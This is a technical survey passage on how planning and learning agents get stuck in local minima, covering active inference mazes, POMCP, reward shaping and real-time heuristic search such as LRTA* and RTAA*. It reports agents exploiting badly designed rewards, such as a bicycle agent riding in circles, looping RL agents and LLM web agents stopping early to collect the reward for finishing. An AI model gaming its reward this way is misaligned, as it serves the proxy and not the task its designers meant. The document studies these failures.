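The same group (Champion, Grześ and Bowman, 2021) later reran this task with a faster way of updating beliefs in *Branching Time Active Inference with Bayesian Filtering*. They used one version with paths of 5 and 8 steps and another with paths of 6, 5 and 8, and gave the planner 25, 50 or 100 iterations. All the runs succeeded, and the new method was about 70 times as fast as the old one. By the rough count above, these versions need about 11 and 18 iterations, so even 25 was more than enough. The rerun confirms that the method works with enough search, but it does not test the threshold again or include the mazes.

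### Frozen lakes and a comparison with POMCP

In the third task, the agent crosses a frozen lake, a grid of more than 100 cells, to fetch a frisbee. Stepping on a hole gives a reward of -1. Any other cell gives a reward between 0 and 1, which rises steadily as the agent's Manhattan distance to the frisbee falls. This agent observes its exact location, so it can tell all the cells apart, but it can still get stuck because it ranks them by their distance to the frisbee. On the first lake, it never reached the frisbee with 10 or 15 iterations and always did with 20. On the second, it always failed with 30 and 40 iterations and always succeeded with 50.

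Champion and colleagues also tested POMCP (partially observable Monte Carlo planning) on the same lakes. This widely used tree search represents the agent's belief by a sample of possible states, here 100. On the first lake, POMCP's success rate rose more gradually.

| Method | Planning iterations | Frisbee reached | Average time per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branching-time active inference | 20 | 100% | 7.9 s |
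| POMCP | 100 | 52% | 3.9 s |
| POMCP | 500 | 89% | 20.6 s |
| POMCP | 1,000 | 97% | 40.4 s |
| POMCP | 2,000 | 93% | 83.2 s |

An iteration means something different in each method, so comparing times is fairer, though times also depend on how well each program is written. The drop from 97 to 93 per cent is small enough that it could be due to chance.

On the second lake, POMCP took a route that did not end at the frisbee, yet it collected nearly the same reward as the agent that got there. Which route collects more depends on the length of the run. They are equal for the first 15 steps. The route to the frisbee is ahead from step 16 to step 23, POMCP's route is ahead from step 24 to step 32, and after that the route to the frisbee is ahead. The runs lasted 30 steps, so the agent that missed the goal did slightly better. POMCP's failure came from the reward, which is given on every step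 for being near the frisbee and not only for reaching it. The shortest route to the frisbee never collected the most reward, because it crosses a part of the lake where rewards are low.

In a fourth task, the agent had to move shapes in an image to one of the bottom corners, squares to the left and ellipses and hearts to the right, but it perceived only which block of pixels each shape was in. With blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, its score rose from 81 per cent at 10 iterations to 89 per cent at 50. With blocks of 4 by 4, it rose from 86 to 97 per cent. The blocks themselves caused part of the remaining error. In the coarser version, the agent's model treats an ellipse at column 24 and one at column 31 as the same state, so the agent moves the ellipse down too early. Neither more search nor a preference over states can separate the two positions.

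### A barrier that the rat could cross

Friston and colleagues had earlier found a similar threshold with another search method. In their simulation, a rat enters an 8-by-8 maze and prefers cells closer to the centre. Some cells give it a mild shock, and it knows which ones. A shock carries a penalty of 1 and a safe cell a penalty of −1. Like Champion's rat, it can move in four directions or stay put.

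The simulated rat was tested with planning horizons of one, three and four steps. With a horizon below four, it stops on the near side of the barrier of shock cells closest to the centre and stays there. With a horizon of four, it takes the shortest safe route, which needs eight moves and at times leads away from the centre. This is more direct evidence than a comparison of iteration counts that looking further ahead keeps the rat from getting stuck, because the horizon measures search depth directly. However, the evidence comes from one maze, with a single deterministic run for each horizon. The horizon needed also depends on the strength of the shocks and of the rat's preference for the centre. The rat can walk straight across the barrier, and might do so if the shocks were weaker or the preference stronger.

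The search takes little computation because it discards unlikely branches. Friston and colleagues count about 10 billion potential paths at a horizon of four, but the planner evaluates only a few hundred. It drops a branch once the probability of the action or of its outcome falls below one in sixteen. Hodson and colleagues warn that this can make an agent miss preferred outcomes deeper in the tree. This matters most at local minima, because a detour begins with moves that score badly, and the planner may discard it before reaching the part that scores well.

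### Larger problems

All these mazes are small, and the agents know them completely. Maisto and colleagues tested a related planner, active inference tree search, on larger problems. One was a deceptive tree of depth $D$ with two actions. At level $d$, the agent can stop and receive $(D-d)/D$, or it can continue. If it continues to the end, it receives 1. With $D = 10$, stopping gives a reward of 0.9 at the first level and 0.8 at the second, and the reward keeps falling with each step towards the best outcome. Random play reaches the end only about once in a thousand tries. With up to 5,000 simulations, the standard UCT search already chose the early rewards at depth 10. The active inference planner reached the end in trees of depth 10, 100 and 1,000, though its performance declined with depth.

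The other large test was RockSample, in which a rover must collect valuable rocks and leave the area, using a sensor that is less reliable at a distance. The table gives average discounted rewards. The scores for POMCP and DESPOT, another tree search for partially observable problems, come from earlier work.

| Method | 12,544 states | 247,808 states |
|---|---|---|
| Active inference tree search | 18.55 | 15.84 |
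| POMCP | 16.80 | 18.64 |
| DESPOT | 20.93 | 21.75 |

The planner can therefore handle far larger problems than the mazes, but it is not the best method for them. Search depth mattered here too. The planner's settings allowed a tree about 19 steps deep. Performance held up when Maisto and colleagues cut the depth to about 7 steps, but collapsed at about 3.

Like the rat with the map, the rover had help from a hand-written rule, which steered the search towards promising rocks, uncertain ones that needed checking and finally the exit. Without the rule, the scores fell to 13.4 and 6.2. In the smaller problem, most of the loss is probably due to the missing rule, since the search tree could still grow to about 7 steps. In the larger problem, the run without the rule was also limited to about 3 steps to save memory, so the effects of the missing rule and the shorter search can't be separated.

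Scale is still a weakness of the approach. Champion, Grześ and Bowman note that their faster planner cannot take images as input, and *Hierarchical Active Inference using Successor Representations* (2026) is motivated by the difficulty of applying active inference to large environments.

### When the missing information is the trap

A single observation can free an agent that is stuck because it does not know the hidden state, though no observation would free the rat in maze B. In the Tiger problem, a standard example, an agent faces two doors, one with a treasure behind it and one with a tiger, and can listen before opening either. Maisto and colleagues turn this into a T-shaped maze, with a value of 2 for the treasure and −2 for the tiger. Picking an arm blindly has an expected value of 0, which is no better than staying put. A cue in the lower arm reveals which side has the treasure. After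 seeing it, the agent gets the treasure with probability 0.9, so its expected value is $0.9 \times 2 - 0.1 \times 2 = 1.6$.

Friston and colleagues ran a similar maze for 32 trials in several versions. A rat that counted only expected rewards and punishments was indifferent between the starting point and the cue, and in some trials it stayed where it was. A rat that used expected free energy, which also includes the value of information, went to the cue even when it planned only one step ahead.

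They then made the cue location slightly unpleasant, with a penalty of 1. The rat with a one-step horizon now stayed at the start in every trial and learned nothing. Knowing which of two arms holds the reward is worth at most $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, in the units of expected free energy, which is less than the penalty. With a horizon of two steps, the rat went to the cue as before, because its plan included the reward that the information would let it collect. Here the rat needed both the value of information and a longer horizon.

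Uncertainty about the maze can have the same effect. When Friston and colleagues removed the rat's knowledge of the shock cells and its preference for the centre, a rat that valued only safety returned to its starting cell after one move and stayed there for the rest of its 64 moves. A rat that also valued learning about the maze visited nearly every cell. With the preference for the centre restored and a horizon of four, the rat needed four visits of eight moves to learn enough of the maze to plan the shortest route.

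Hodson and colleagues extended this planner to also predict how future observations would improve its model. They tested it on a 10-by-10 grid where food and other resources move with the seasons. In early trials, agents using the extended planner survived 8.2 per cent longer than those using the original, and they reached the same final performance 40 per cent faster.

In *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026) build the value of information into the agent's model as additional priors. They found that the agent seeks information because of these priors. Their method also works in DoorKey, an 8-by-8 grid world that the agent sees only in part. DoorKey is too large for earlier planners of this type that store their models as tables. In a maze with random transitions, the method did better than planners that commit to a fixed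 sequence of actions, because it can choose each action based on the state it has reached.

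## Intermediate goals and reward shaping

The hand-made map of maze B graded every cell, but a designer may know only a few places the agent should pass on its way. Torresan and colleagues classify preferences by how concentrated they are and by whether they change over time. A hard goal puts almost all the preferred probability on one state, while a soft goal spreads it over several, for example by giving more to cells nearer the exit. With goal shaping, the agent has a separate preference distribution for each time step, so it can aim for one cell at step 1 and another at step 2. Without goal shaping, the same distribution applies at every step. By this classification, the maze rat's preference for short distances and the hand-made map are both soft goals, and neither uses shaping because neither changes during a run.

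In the small grid from earlier, where the rat stands at (2,0) behind a wall, a designer using hard goals with shaping could set (2,1) as the goal for step 1, (2,2) for step 2, and so on to the exit. The rat could follow these goals by looking one step ahead, but the designer would already have to know a route to the exit to write them.

### Speed and cost in an open grid

Torresan and colleagues compared the four combinations in a 3-by-3 grid without obstacles. The agents started in the top left corner and had to reach the bottom right one, four moves away. They could see which cell they were in, but had to learn what their actions did. Each episode had five time steps, which allowed exactly four moves. The four actions make 256 possible four-move plans, six of which reach the goal. Ten agents of each kind ran for 200 episodes each.

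With hard goals and shaping, all ten agents reached the goal in every episode from the eighth onwards. With soft goals and shaping, they took longer to learn, and some still failed occasionally after episode 17. Without shaping, the success rate fell sharply around episode 50 and then recovered, and at least 60 per cent of the agents succeeded in most later episodes. Over the whole experiment, the unshaped agents spent 15 per cent of their time in the goal cell with soft goals and 14.2 per cent with hard ones. An agent could spend at most one of an episode's five steps there, so they succeeded in about 75 per cent of episodes with soft goals and 71 per cent with hard ones. With only ten agents of each kind, this difference is too small to show that either type of goal works better without shaping.

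The unshaped agents failed partly because the risk term can score an unfamiliar plan better than a correct one. Suppose the preference gives the goal cell a probability of 0.92 and each of the other eight cells 0.01. A step certain to end in one of those eight has a risk of about 4.6. If the agent has no idea where a step leads and gives all nine cells the same probability, the risk is only about 1.9. A correct plan that passes through other cells for three steps and reaches the goal on the fourth has a total risk of 13.9. A plan with four unpredictable steps totals 7.6, so it looks better. Under hard goals with shaping, the correct plan matches its target at every step and totals about 0.3.

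Other terms in the agents' calculation limited the damage by penalising unfamiliar plans. It also helped that the agents chose the action with the most support across all plans instead of following the single best plan. Soft goals with shaping had a different weakness, because a predictable move puts the agent in one cell, which can never match a preference spread over several. Every plan therefore kept a substantial risk, and the correct ones did not stand out.

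Shaping also reduced what the agents learned. The shaped agents settled on one of the six correct routes, while the unshaped agents found all six and ended with a more accurate model of the grid. Torresan and colleagues suggest that the unshaped agents might cope better if a route were blocked, but they did not test this. The experiment also does not show whether shaping is safe. A badly chosen intermediate goal can create local minima, but this grid had no obstacles, so the Manhattan distance equalled the true cost-to-go and had no local minima.

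### One intermediate goal behind a wall

The rat's grid has a local minimum, which a single intermediate goal can remove. Until the rat has visited the intermediate goal, its heuristic is the Manhattan distance to that cell plus the Manhattan distance from there to the exit. Afterwards, it is again just the Manhattan distance from the rat to the exit. The table gives the heuristic's values on the way out for two possible intermediate goals, both on the shortest route.

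| Cell | No intermediate goal | Via (1,2) | Via (0,1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2,0), start | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| (2,1) | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| (2,2) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| (1,2) | 3 | 3 | 3 |

If the intermediate goal is the cell (1,2), on top of the wall, the value falls by one at each step, and the rat can leave by looking one step ahead. The designer has to know only one cell of the route. If the intermediate goal is (0,1), on the far side of the wall, the rat moves up to (2,1) and stops, because every open neighbour has a value of 4. The local minimum has moved by one cell. An intermediate goal on the right route therefore helps only if the heuristic can guide the agent to it.

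### Rewards for getting closer

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards instead of a preference distribution. It usually tries to maximise the discounted return, $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Earlier, $\gamma$ was the precision of the rat's preferences, but from here on it is the discount factor. If only the goal gives a reward, an untrained agent may wander for a long time before it receives any. Reward shaping adds rewards along the way. Torresan and colleagues regard goal shaping as its counterpart in active inference.

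The added rewards can change what the agent learns to do. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, as quoted by Klassen (2016) in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, the agent received a reward whenever it rode towards the goal and no penalty when it rode away. It learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, collecting rewards on the part of each lap that headed towards the goal.

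Klassen reduces the problem to four positions in a row with a goal at the end. Each move along the row has a reward of −1, and the final move into the goal has a reward of 100. If a designer adds a bonus of 3 for every move towards the goal, a step forward gives 2 and a step back still gives −1, so each round trip adds 1 to the total. Without discounting, an agent that goes back and forth long enough collects more reward than one that reaches the goal. If a step back also carries a penalty of 3, the round trip totals −2, as it did before the designer added the bonus.

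### Why the best policy stays the same

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this correction into a general method. The designer chooses a potential $\Phi(s)$, a number for each state that is higher for more promising states. For the rat it could be $\Phi(s) = -h(s)$. A move from $s$ to $s'$ then earns the extra reward

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

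Over a sequence of states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_H$, almost everything cancels. The first step contributes $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$, and the second step, discounted once, contributes $-\gamma\Phi(s_1)$. The same happens to every state between the first and the last:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^H\,\Phi(s_H) - \Phi(s_0).$$

If the agent goes on forever, $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, then $\gamma^H\Phi(s_H)$ shrinks to zero as $H$ grows. The shaping rewards then add up to $-\Phi(s_0)$, whatever the agent does. They change the total reward of every policy (a rule that gives an action for each state) that starts in $s_0$ by the same amount, so the best policy remains the best. Klassen points out that near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal.

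A loop of $L$ steps that returns to $s_0$ earns $(\gamma^L - 1)\Phi(s_0)$. Without discounting, this is zero. With discounting and a negative potential, it is slightly above zero, but an agent that repeats the loop forever collects $-\Phi(s_0)$ in total, the same as under any other policy. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions that single steps within the loop can still earn a positive reward.

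The same paper restates a converse from Ng and colleagues. If the designer knows nothing about the environment's transitions and rewards, this form is essentially the only one guaranteed to preserve the best policies. The theorem holds even for a poor potential, but a good one makes learning easier. If $\Phi$ equals each state's value under the best policy, the remaining value is zero everywhere and the agent only needs to compare single steps, as a planner with a perfect heuristic does.

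Intermediate goals fit into this form as well. In a second grid described by Klassen, the agent must collect four flags in order before it goes to the goal. The potential there is

$$\Phi(s) = -\frac{5 - n - 0.5}{5}\,t,$$

where $n$ is the number of flags collected and $t$ is an estimate of how many steps it takes to reach the goal directly. Each flag raises the potential by $t/5$. The state has to record which flags the agent already has, so that it cannot earn the same increase twice. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) generalises this by letting the potential depend on the whole history of visited states, and the cancellation still works.

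### What remains when planning stops

For a planner with a horizon of $H$ steps, the last term does not generally vanish. Shaping adds $\gamma^H\Phi(s_H) - \Phi(s_0)$ to the score of each plan. All plans start in the same state, so $\Phi(s_0)$ does not affect their ranking, but they can end in different states, so the potential acts as a heuristic at the end of the plan. If every move costs 1, $\gamma = 1$ and $\Phi = -h$, the best plan has the lowest $H + h(s_H)$, which is the cost so far plus the estimated remaining cost.

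In the rat's grid, this term brings back the trap. Let $\Phi = -h$, where $h$ is the plain Manhattan distance, and let $\gamma = 0.9$. The table gives the total shaping reward for the shortest way out and for standing still at (2,0).

| Horizon | Shaping reward for leaving | Shaping reward for staying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.70 | 0.20 |
| 3 | −0.19 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 1.41 | 0.82 |
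| 6 | 2.00 | 0.94 |
| No limit | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Suppose the only real reward is at the exit, six moves away. Without shaping, a planner with a horizon of three rates all its plans equally and might leave by chance, but shaping makes it prefer to stay. At a horizon of five, shaping helps because the rat leaves even though the exit is still one move beyond its horizon. These thresholds apply to the planner that scores only the last cell of each plan. The theorem holds in the bottom row, where the shaping rewards are equal and the real reward at the exit determines the choice.

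Learning agents face the same problem when training episodes have limited length. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that each step adds the potential of the new state and the next step subtracts it. Nothing subtracts the potential of the final state, so an agent can raise its return by ending the episode in a state with a high potential.

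### Repairs and their costs

*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) credits Eck and colleagues (2016) with first noting this failure, in their work on online planning under partial observability. The remaining term can be useful to an online planner because it indicates where rewards may lie beyond the horizon. Eck and colleagues keep it and let the potential depend on the agent's belief. But a potential that ranks beliefs wrongly can mislead the planner, as the Manhattan distance misleads the rat.

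Grześ (2017) removes the term by setting the potential to zero in the last state of every episode. The shaping rewards then always add up to $-\Phi(s_0)$, which restores the original ranking of policies but leaves no guidance in the total. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) illustrates this with a task in which only the goal gives a reward. All finite attempts that miss the goal get the same return, however close they came, so the paper's method keeps the final potentials. In the rat example, zero potential at the horizon would make all three-step plans equal again. The rat would no longer prefer the dead end, but it would also lose the advantage it had at a horizon of five. A learning agent loses less, because it also learns from the rewards of single steps.

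A third option is to reduce the shaping rewards during training until they reach zero, so that by the end the agent is optimising only the real reward. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes an algorithm by Behboudian and colleagues (2022) that does this. Removing the shaping does not help a planner with a short horizon, which needs an estimate of what lies beyond that horizon at every move.

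Setting the potential to zero at the end of an episode can also be harmful while the agent is still learning. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, trained agents in a 9-by-9 grid with a line of lava that has a single opening. Stepping into lava ends the episode. Their potentials are negative, rising from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal for an agent that makes steady progress, so stepping into lava raises the potential to zero and earns a shaping reward. Halfway along, this reward is about 0.5 under the straight-line potential, while the best step towards the goal earns about 0.12. Stepping into lava is never the best policy, because over a whole episode it earns no more shaping reward than success does and misses the reward for the goal, but an agent at the start of training has not yet learned this.

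The table shows results for ten runs with each kind of reward. The agent saw only a 7-by-7 area around itself. The last column covers the first sixth of training.

| Added reward | Final success | Runs that never learned | Early episodes ending in lava |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 1 | 22.5% |
| Potential from straight-line distance | 61% | 3 | 53.3% |
| Potential from shortest-path distance | 93% | 0 | 28.9% |
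| Bonus for getting closer, no penalty for moving away | 0% | 10 | 7.7% |

The bonus in the last row used the same straight-line distance as the second row, but without the subtraction that makes the terms cancel. Going back and forth between two cells could earn a discounted total of about 2, comparable to the value of reaching the goal. None of the agents with this bonus learned the task, nor did any in ten further runs in a grid with a wall instead of lava. Their greedy policies, which always take the action rated best, went in loops in almost every episode, the same failure as in the bicycle example.

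The straight-line potential is guaranteed to preserve the best policy, but it did not detectably improve on the unshaped reward. Only the shortest-path potential, which takes the lava into account, clearly sped up learning. Ng and colleagues' 1999 grid experiments had no walls, so the Manhattan distance was a good potential. Preserving the best policy does not ensure that an agent will find it, and a distance that ignores obstacles can still slow the search.

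Even the shortest-path potential sometimes failed. When Khabibullaev and Dandekar reduced the agent's view to 5 by 5 in the grid with a wall, three of ten runs ended in loops and never learned, whereas all ten unshaped runs succeeded. In the failed runs, an episode that ran out of time collected more undiscounted reward (about 2.6) than one that reached the goal (about 2.1). Raising the potential by a constant reversed this ordering in the runs that learned, but two of ten runs still failed. The cause of the failures is unknown.

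### Subgoals for web agents

Agents built on large language models often get stuck too. Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026), in *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, tested them on WebArena-Lite, 165 tasks on sites such as online shops, maps and the code-hosting platform GitLab. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 48 per cent of all attempts ended with the agent repeating the same actions.

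Wang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro split each task into subgoals. For example, the subgoals for opening the first item on a to-do list were to log in to GitLab, go to the list, review it and open the item. In one method, the agent checks which subgoals it has reached before it chooses its next step. This raised the success rate from 23.0 to 32.1 per cent and cut the share of stuck attempts to 40 per cent, but the share of attempts that stopped in the wrong place rose from 9.5 to 12.0 per cent.

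The other method, MiRA, uses subgoals for reward shaping during training. A separate model learns to estimate progress $P(s)$ between 0 and 1 from past runs, with targets that rise steadily from one completed subgoal to the next. The agent's reward becomes

$$r' = r + \alpha\,\big[P(s_{t+1}) - P(s_t)\big],$$

where $r$ is the original reward for success and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the shaping.

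This training raised the success rate of Gemma 3, an open model with 12 billion parameters, from 6.4 to 43.0 per cent. Most of the gain came from an earlier stage, when imitating successful examples brought the rate to 30.9 per cent. Reinforcement learning without the progress estimate raised it to about 35 per cent, so shaping added about 8 percentage points, or 13 of the 165 tasks. The share of stuck attempts fell from about 33 per cent after the imitation stage to about 21 per cent, but wrong endings rose to about 31 per cent. Wang and colleagues saw such a rise in all their trained agents and attribute it to the large reward for finishing, which encourages an agent to stop before it is sure.

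The guarantee of Ng and colleagues does not hold for MiRA. The shaping reward has no $\gamma$, so its intermediate terms cancel completely only if there is no discounting. Even then, $\alpha P(s_T)$ remains at the end of an episode, so an attempt that fails with most of its subgoals complete earns more than one that fails early. The progress estimate also changes during training. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that practical methods of this kind relax the guarantee, but argue that theirs does not bias the agent away from the real task, because a separate model estimates final success from the original reward alone. The separation is incomplete, however, because the shaped reward still enters the calculation that updates the agent.

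How much this matters depends on how well the subgoals track success. Of the attempts that completed every subgoal, 79 per cent succeeded at the task. Only 60 per cent of successful attempts completed every subgoal, so the agent sometimes found a valid route that the list did not include. The share of subgoals completed was a better measure. Given one successful and one failed attempt, the successful one had completed the larger share about 84 per cent of the time, with ties counted as half. The method does not help an agent that cannot reach the first subgoal.

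A language model can also write the reward function itself. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that such rewards aren't guaranteed to preserve the best policy either, because they need not be potential-based. If the agent gets a bonus at every step, it can collect more reward by prolonging an episode than by finishing it. Rewarding each milestone only once prevents this, but can still change which route is best. If a milestone adds 5 to the total reward and the detour to reach it subtracts 4, the agent will take the detour. Under potential-based shaping with the final potential at zero, later steps would subtract the 5 again.

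### Learning the preferences

A designer who cannot write down good intermediate preferences can let the agent learn them, as Hodson and colleagues do. A reinforcement learner can use its own value estimates as the potential. Khabibullaev and Dandekar report that Adamczyk and colleagues (2025) found that this helped learning in some environments and made it worse in others.

Torresan and colleagues mention two approaches from active inference. Sajid and colleagues (2021) put a Dirichlet prior on the preferences, which in effect keeps a count for each outcome and turns the counts into probabilities. If those counts come from the agent's own experience, the agent can learn to prefer the place where it is stuck. For example, if each of the 16 open cells in the rat's grid starts with a count of 1 and the rat then spends 20 turns at (2,0), that cell gets 58 per cent of the preference.

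Shin, Kim and Hwang (2022) learn preferences from experts instead, which avoids this problem if the experts reach the goal. The learned preferences still depend on what the agent records from the experts' routes. Suppose an expert walks the shortest way out of the rat's grid several times. Counting the expert's visits to each cell separately for each time step would yield hard goals with shaping, with one cell after another leading to the exit. A single count over all time steps would rate every cell on the route equally, so at (2,0) the rat would have no more reason to move up than to stay.

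## Correcting the heuristic while acting

An agent that turns its own visits into preferences can come to prefer the place where it is stuck. An agent using the algorithm LRTA* (Learning Real-Time A*) instead raises a cell's heuristic value when the cell turns out to be further from the goal than that value indicated. Eventually the cell no longer looks attractive, and the agent leaves. LRTA* needs neither a designer's map nor a long planning horizon.

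Korf (1988), in *Real-Time Heuristic Search*, introduced LRTA*. In its simplest form, the agent repeats three steps until it stands on the goal.

1. Look ahead: for each neighbouring state $s'$, it adds the cost of the move, $c(s,s')$, to the heuristic value $h(s')$.
2. Update: it stores the lowest of these sums as the new value of its present state, $h(s) \leftarrow \min_{s'} [c(s,s') + h(s')]$.
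3. Act: it moves to the neighbour that gave the lowest sum.

Robots also alternate between planning and acting. The planner in *Parallel Heuristic Search as Inference for Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning Models* (2025) has a fixed time for each search, such as three seconds. If it has not found a complete path by then, the robot executes the first few actions of the most promising partial path, observes the result and plans again. Replanning alone does not get the rat away from the wall, but the update step changes the values that the rat compares.

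### Filling a depression

The 26-move run of LRTA* in the small grid shows how a depression fills up. The rat has to move on every turn, and when several neighbours tie, it prefers a step down, then a step away from the exit, then a step up. Its first nine turns are:

| Turn | Cell | Lowest value next to it | Old value | New value | Next cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2,0) | 3 | 2 | 4 | (3,0) |
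| 2 | (3,0) | 4 | 3 | 5 | (4,0) |
| 3 | (4,0) | 5 | 4 | 6 | (5,0) |
| 4 | (5,0) | 6 | 5 | 7 | (5,1) |
| 5 | (5,1) | 5 | 6 | 6 | (4,1) |
| 6 | (4,1) | 4 | 5 | 5 | (3,1) |
| 7 | (3,1) | 3 | 4 | 4 | (2,1) |
| 8 | (2,1) | 4 | 3 | 5 | (2,0) |
| 9 | (2,0) | 5 | 4 | 6 | (3,0) |

The first update removes the local minimum at (2,0) but creates new ones at (3,0) and (2,1), whose neighbours now all have a value of 4. The rat has to fill those too. When it reaches the exit, all eight cells of the depression have their true values, 6 to 9 in the bottom row and 5 to 8 in the middle row. If it starts again from (2,0) with these values, it gets out in six moves. Korf proved more generally that if the initial heuristic never overestimates and the agent breaks ties at random, repeated runs make the values along every optimal path exact.

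The length of the first run follows from a simple calculation. On each turn, the rat sets the value of the cell it leaves to one more than the value of the cell it enters. The sum of the values of all cells except the one it occupies therefore grows by exactly one per move. Koenig and Likhachev (2006), in *Real-Time Adaptive A\**, use this sum to prove that an agent reaches its goal. Over a whole run, it gives

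$$\text{path cost} = h_0(\text{start}) + \text{total increase in the heuristic values},$$

where $h_0$ is the initial heuristic. In the rat's grid, the values in the depression start out 24 too low in total, and 2 + 24 = 26. Because these updates never raise a value above the true cost, 26 moves is also the longest run that any tie-breaking rule could produce. The lucky run of six moves needs a total increase of only 4.

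Sturtevant and Bulitko show in *Reaching the Goal in Real-Time Heuristic Search* that a single update can raise a value by at most 2 if every step has length 1 and the heuristic is consistent. Because the values of neighbouring cells can differ by at most 1, raising one cell's value by $\Delta$ requires raising the value of a cell $d$ steps away by at least $\Delta - 2d$. On an open grid, with $4d$ cells at distance $d$, raising one value by 10 requires a total increase of at least 170 across 41 cells. Raising it by 20 requires at least 1,340 across 181 cells. The total increase grows faster than the number of cells, so the agent has to visit each cell more often.

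Sturtevant and Bulitko tested this prediction on 600 path-finding problems from the video game *Dragon Age: Origins*, all with a shortest path of about 400. They plotted the distance travelled against $x$, the largest increase in any one cell, and fitted curves by eye. For an agent that examines one state per search, the curve was $400 + 2.7x^{2.5}$. For one that examines 100, it was $400 + 0.03x^{2.65}$. Examining more states greatly reduced the extra distance travelled, but that distance still rose steeply with the size of the error.

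### Updating many cells in one search

LSS-LRTA* (local search space LRTA*) and RTAA* (Real-Time Adaptive A*) both search further before they act. Each runs A* from the agent's cell until it has expanded a fixed number of states, called the lookahead, or is about to expand the goal. The agent then moves toward the frontier state with the lowest $g + h$. The two algorithms differ in how they update the heuristic values of the expanded states.

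LSS-LRTA* gives each expanded state the lowest available sum of the cost of reaching a frontier state and that frontier state's value. This is the most accurate value that the search can justify, but computing it requires a second pass from the frontier inwards. RTAA* needs only one subtraction per state,

$$h(s) \leftarrow f_{\min} - g(s),$$

where $f_{\min}$ is the lowest $g + h$ on the frontier. With a consistent heuristic, every route to the goal costs at least $f_{\min}$. A route through $s$ has already used up $g(s)$ when it gets there, so at least the difference remains.

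Suppose the rat at (2,0) uses a lookahead of 4 and the search expands the four cells in the table. The lowest score on the frontier is then 6.

| Cell | $g$ | Old value | RTAA* | LSS-LRTA* | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2,0) | 0 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| (2,1) | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| (3,0) | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| (4,0) | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 8 |

Both methods fully correct the estimate for (2,0) before the rat moves, whereas one-step LRTA* needed two visits. RTAA* does not improve the estimate for (4,0), because its subtraction uses the best frontier cell even for states far from it.

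### Lookahead on game maps

Hernández and Baier tested both methods on 12 maps, six from *Dragon Age* and six from *StarCraft*, with 500 random problems on each. The agent did not know the maps. It assumed that every cell was open until it stood next to a blocked one, and it searched again whenever it found an obstacle on its path. It was therefore correcting its map as well as its heuristic. The averages for RTAA* were:

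| Lookahead | Path cost | Searches per problem | Time per search (ms) | Total computing time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,146,014 | 1,058,265 | 0.0004 | 447.9 |
| 2 | 919,410 | 747,824 | 0.0006 | 475.4 |
| 16 | 188,346 | 67,652 | 0.0040 | 269.1 |
| 64 | 48,268 | 9,138 | 0.0159 | 145.7 |
| 128 | 25,682 | 3,854 | 0.0326 | 125.8 |
| 256 | 13,962 | 1,941 | 0.0647 | 125.6 |
| 512 | 7,704 | 1,220 | 0.1078 | 131.6 |

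Raising the lookahead from 1 to 512 makes each search about 270 times as slow, but the agent needs only about 1/870 as many searches, so total computing time falls. Along the way, total time rises slightly between lookaheads of 1 and 2, reaches its lowest point at about 256, and rises again at 512, where the agent makes 37 per cent fewer searches than at 256 but each takes 67 per cent longer. One reason for the rise at 512 is that the agent cannot use much of a longer plan. It covers a distance of about 7 per search at a lookahead of 256 and about 6 at 512, probably because it soon meets a wall that was not on its map.

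The best lookahead depends on the terrain and on whether the designer wants shorter paths or less computing time. In Koenig and Likhachev's tests on 2,500 random mazes of 151 by 151 cells, RTAA*'s total search time fell from 49 milliseconds at a lookahead of 1 to 22 at 17, then rose to 55 at 89 and 226 with no limit. The paths kept getting shorter as the lookahead grew, from about 249,000 steps at a lookahead of 1 to 34,000 at 17 and 5,700 with no limit.

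At the same lookahead, LSS-LRTA* finds shorter paths than RTAA* because its values are more accurate, but it takes longer to search. On the game maps with a lookahead of 128, its paths had a length of 22,471, and each search took 0.0750 milliseconds, more than twice as long as RTAA*'s. If both methods get about 0.036 milliseconds per search, RTAA* can use a lookahead of 128 and LSS-LRTA* only 64, and RTAA*'s paths are then about 36 per cent shorter. For these agents, the extra lookahead more than made up for RTAA*'s less accurate values.

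An agent can also escape a local minimum without changing the heuristic. Time-Bounded A* runs a single A* search from the agent's original position and continues it from turn to turn. On each turn, the agent heads for the most promising state found so far, even if it has to walk back along its own path. Hernández and Baier report that this method does much better than LSS-LRTA* when the agent knows the map in advance. *Real-Time LaCAM for Real-Time MAPF* (2025) applies the same idea to many agents that must find paths without colliding.

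### Steering away from a depression

LSS-LRTA* and RTAA* fill depressions faster than LRTA*, but they still choose the move with the lowest score, which can keep them in a depression until its values have risen enough. Hernández and Baier add a rule called depression avoidance. It relies on a theorem that, if the initial heuristic is consistent, a state was in a cost-sensitive depression when an update first raised its value.

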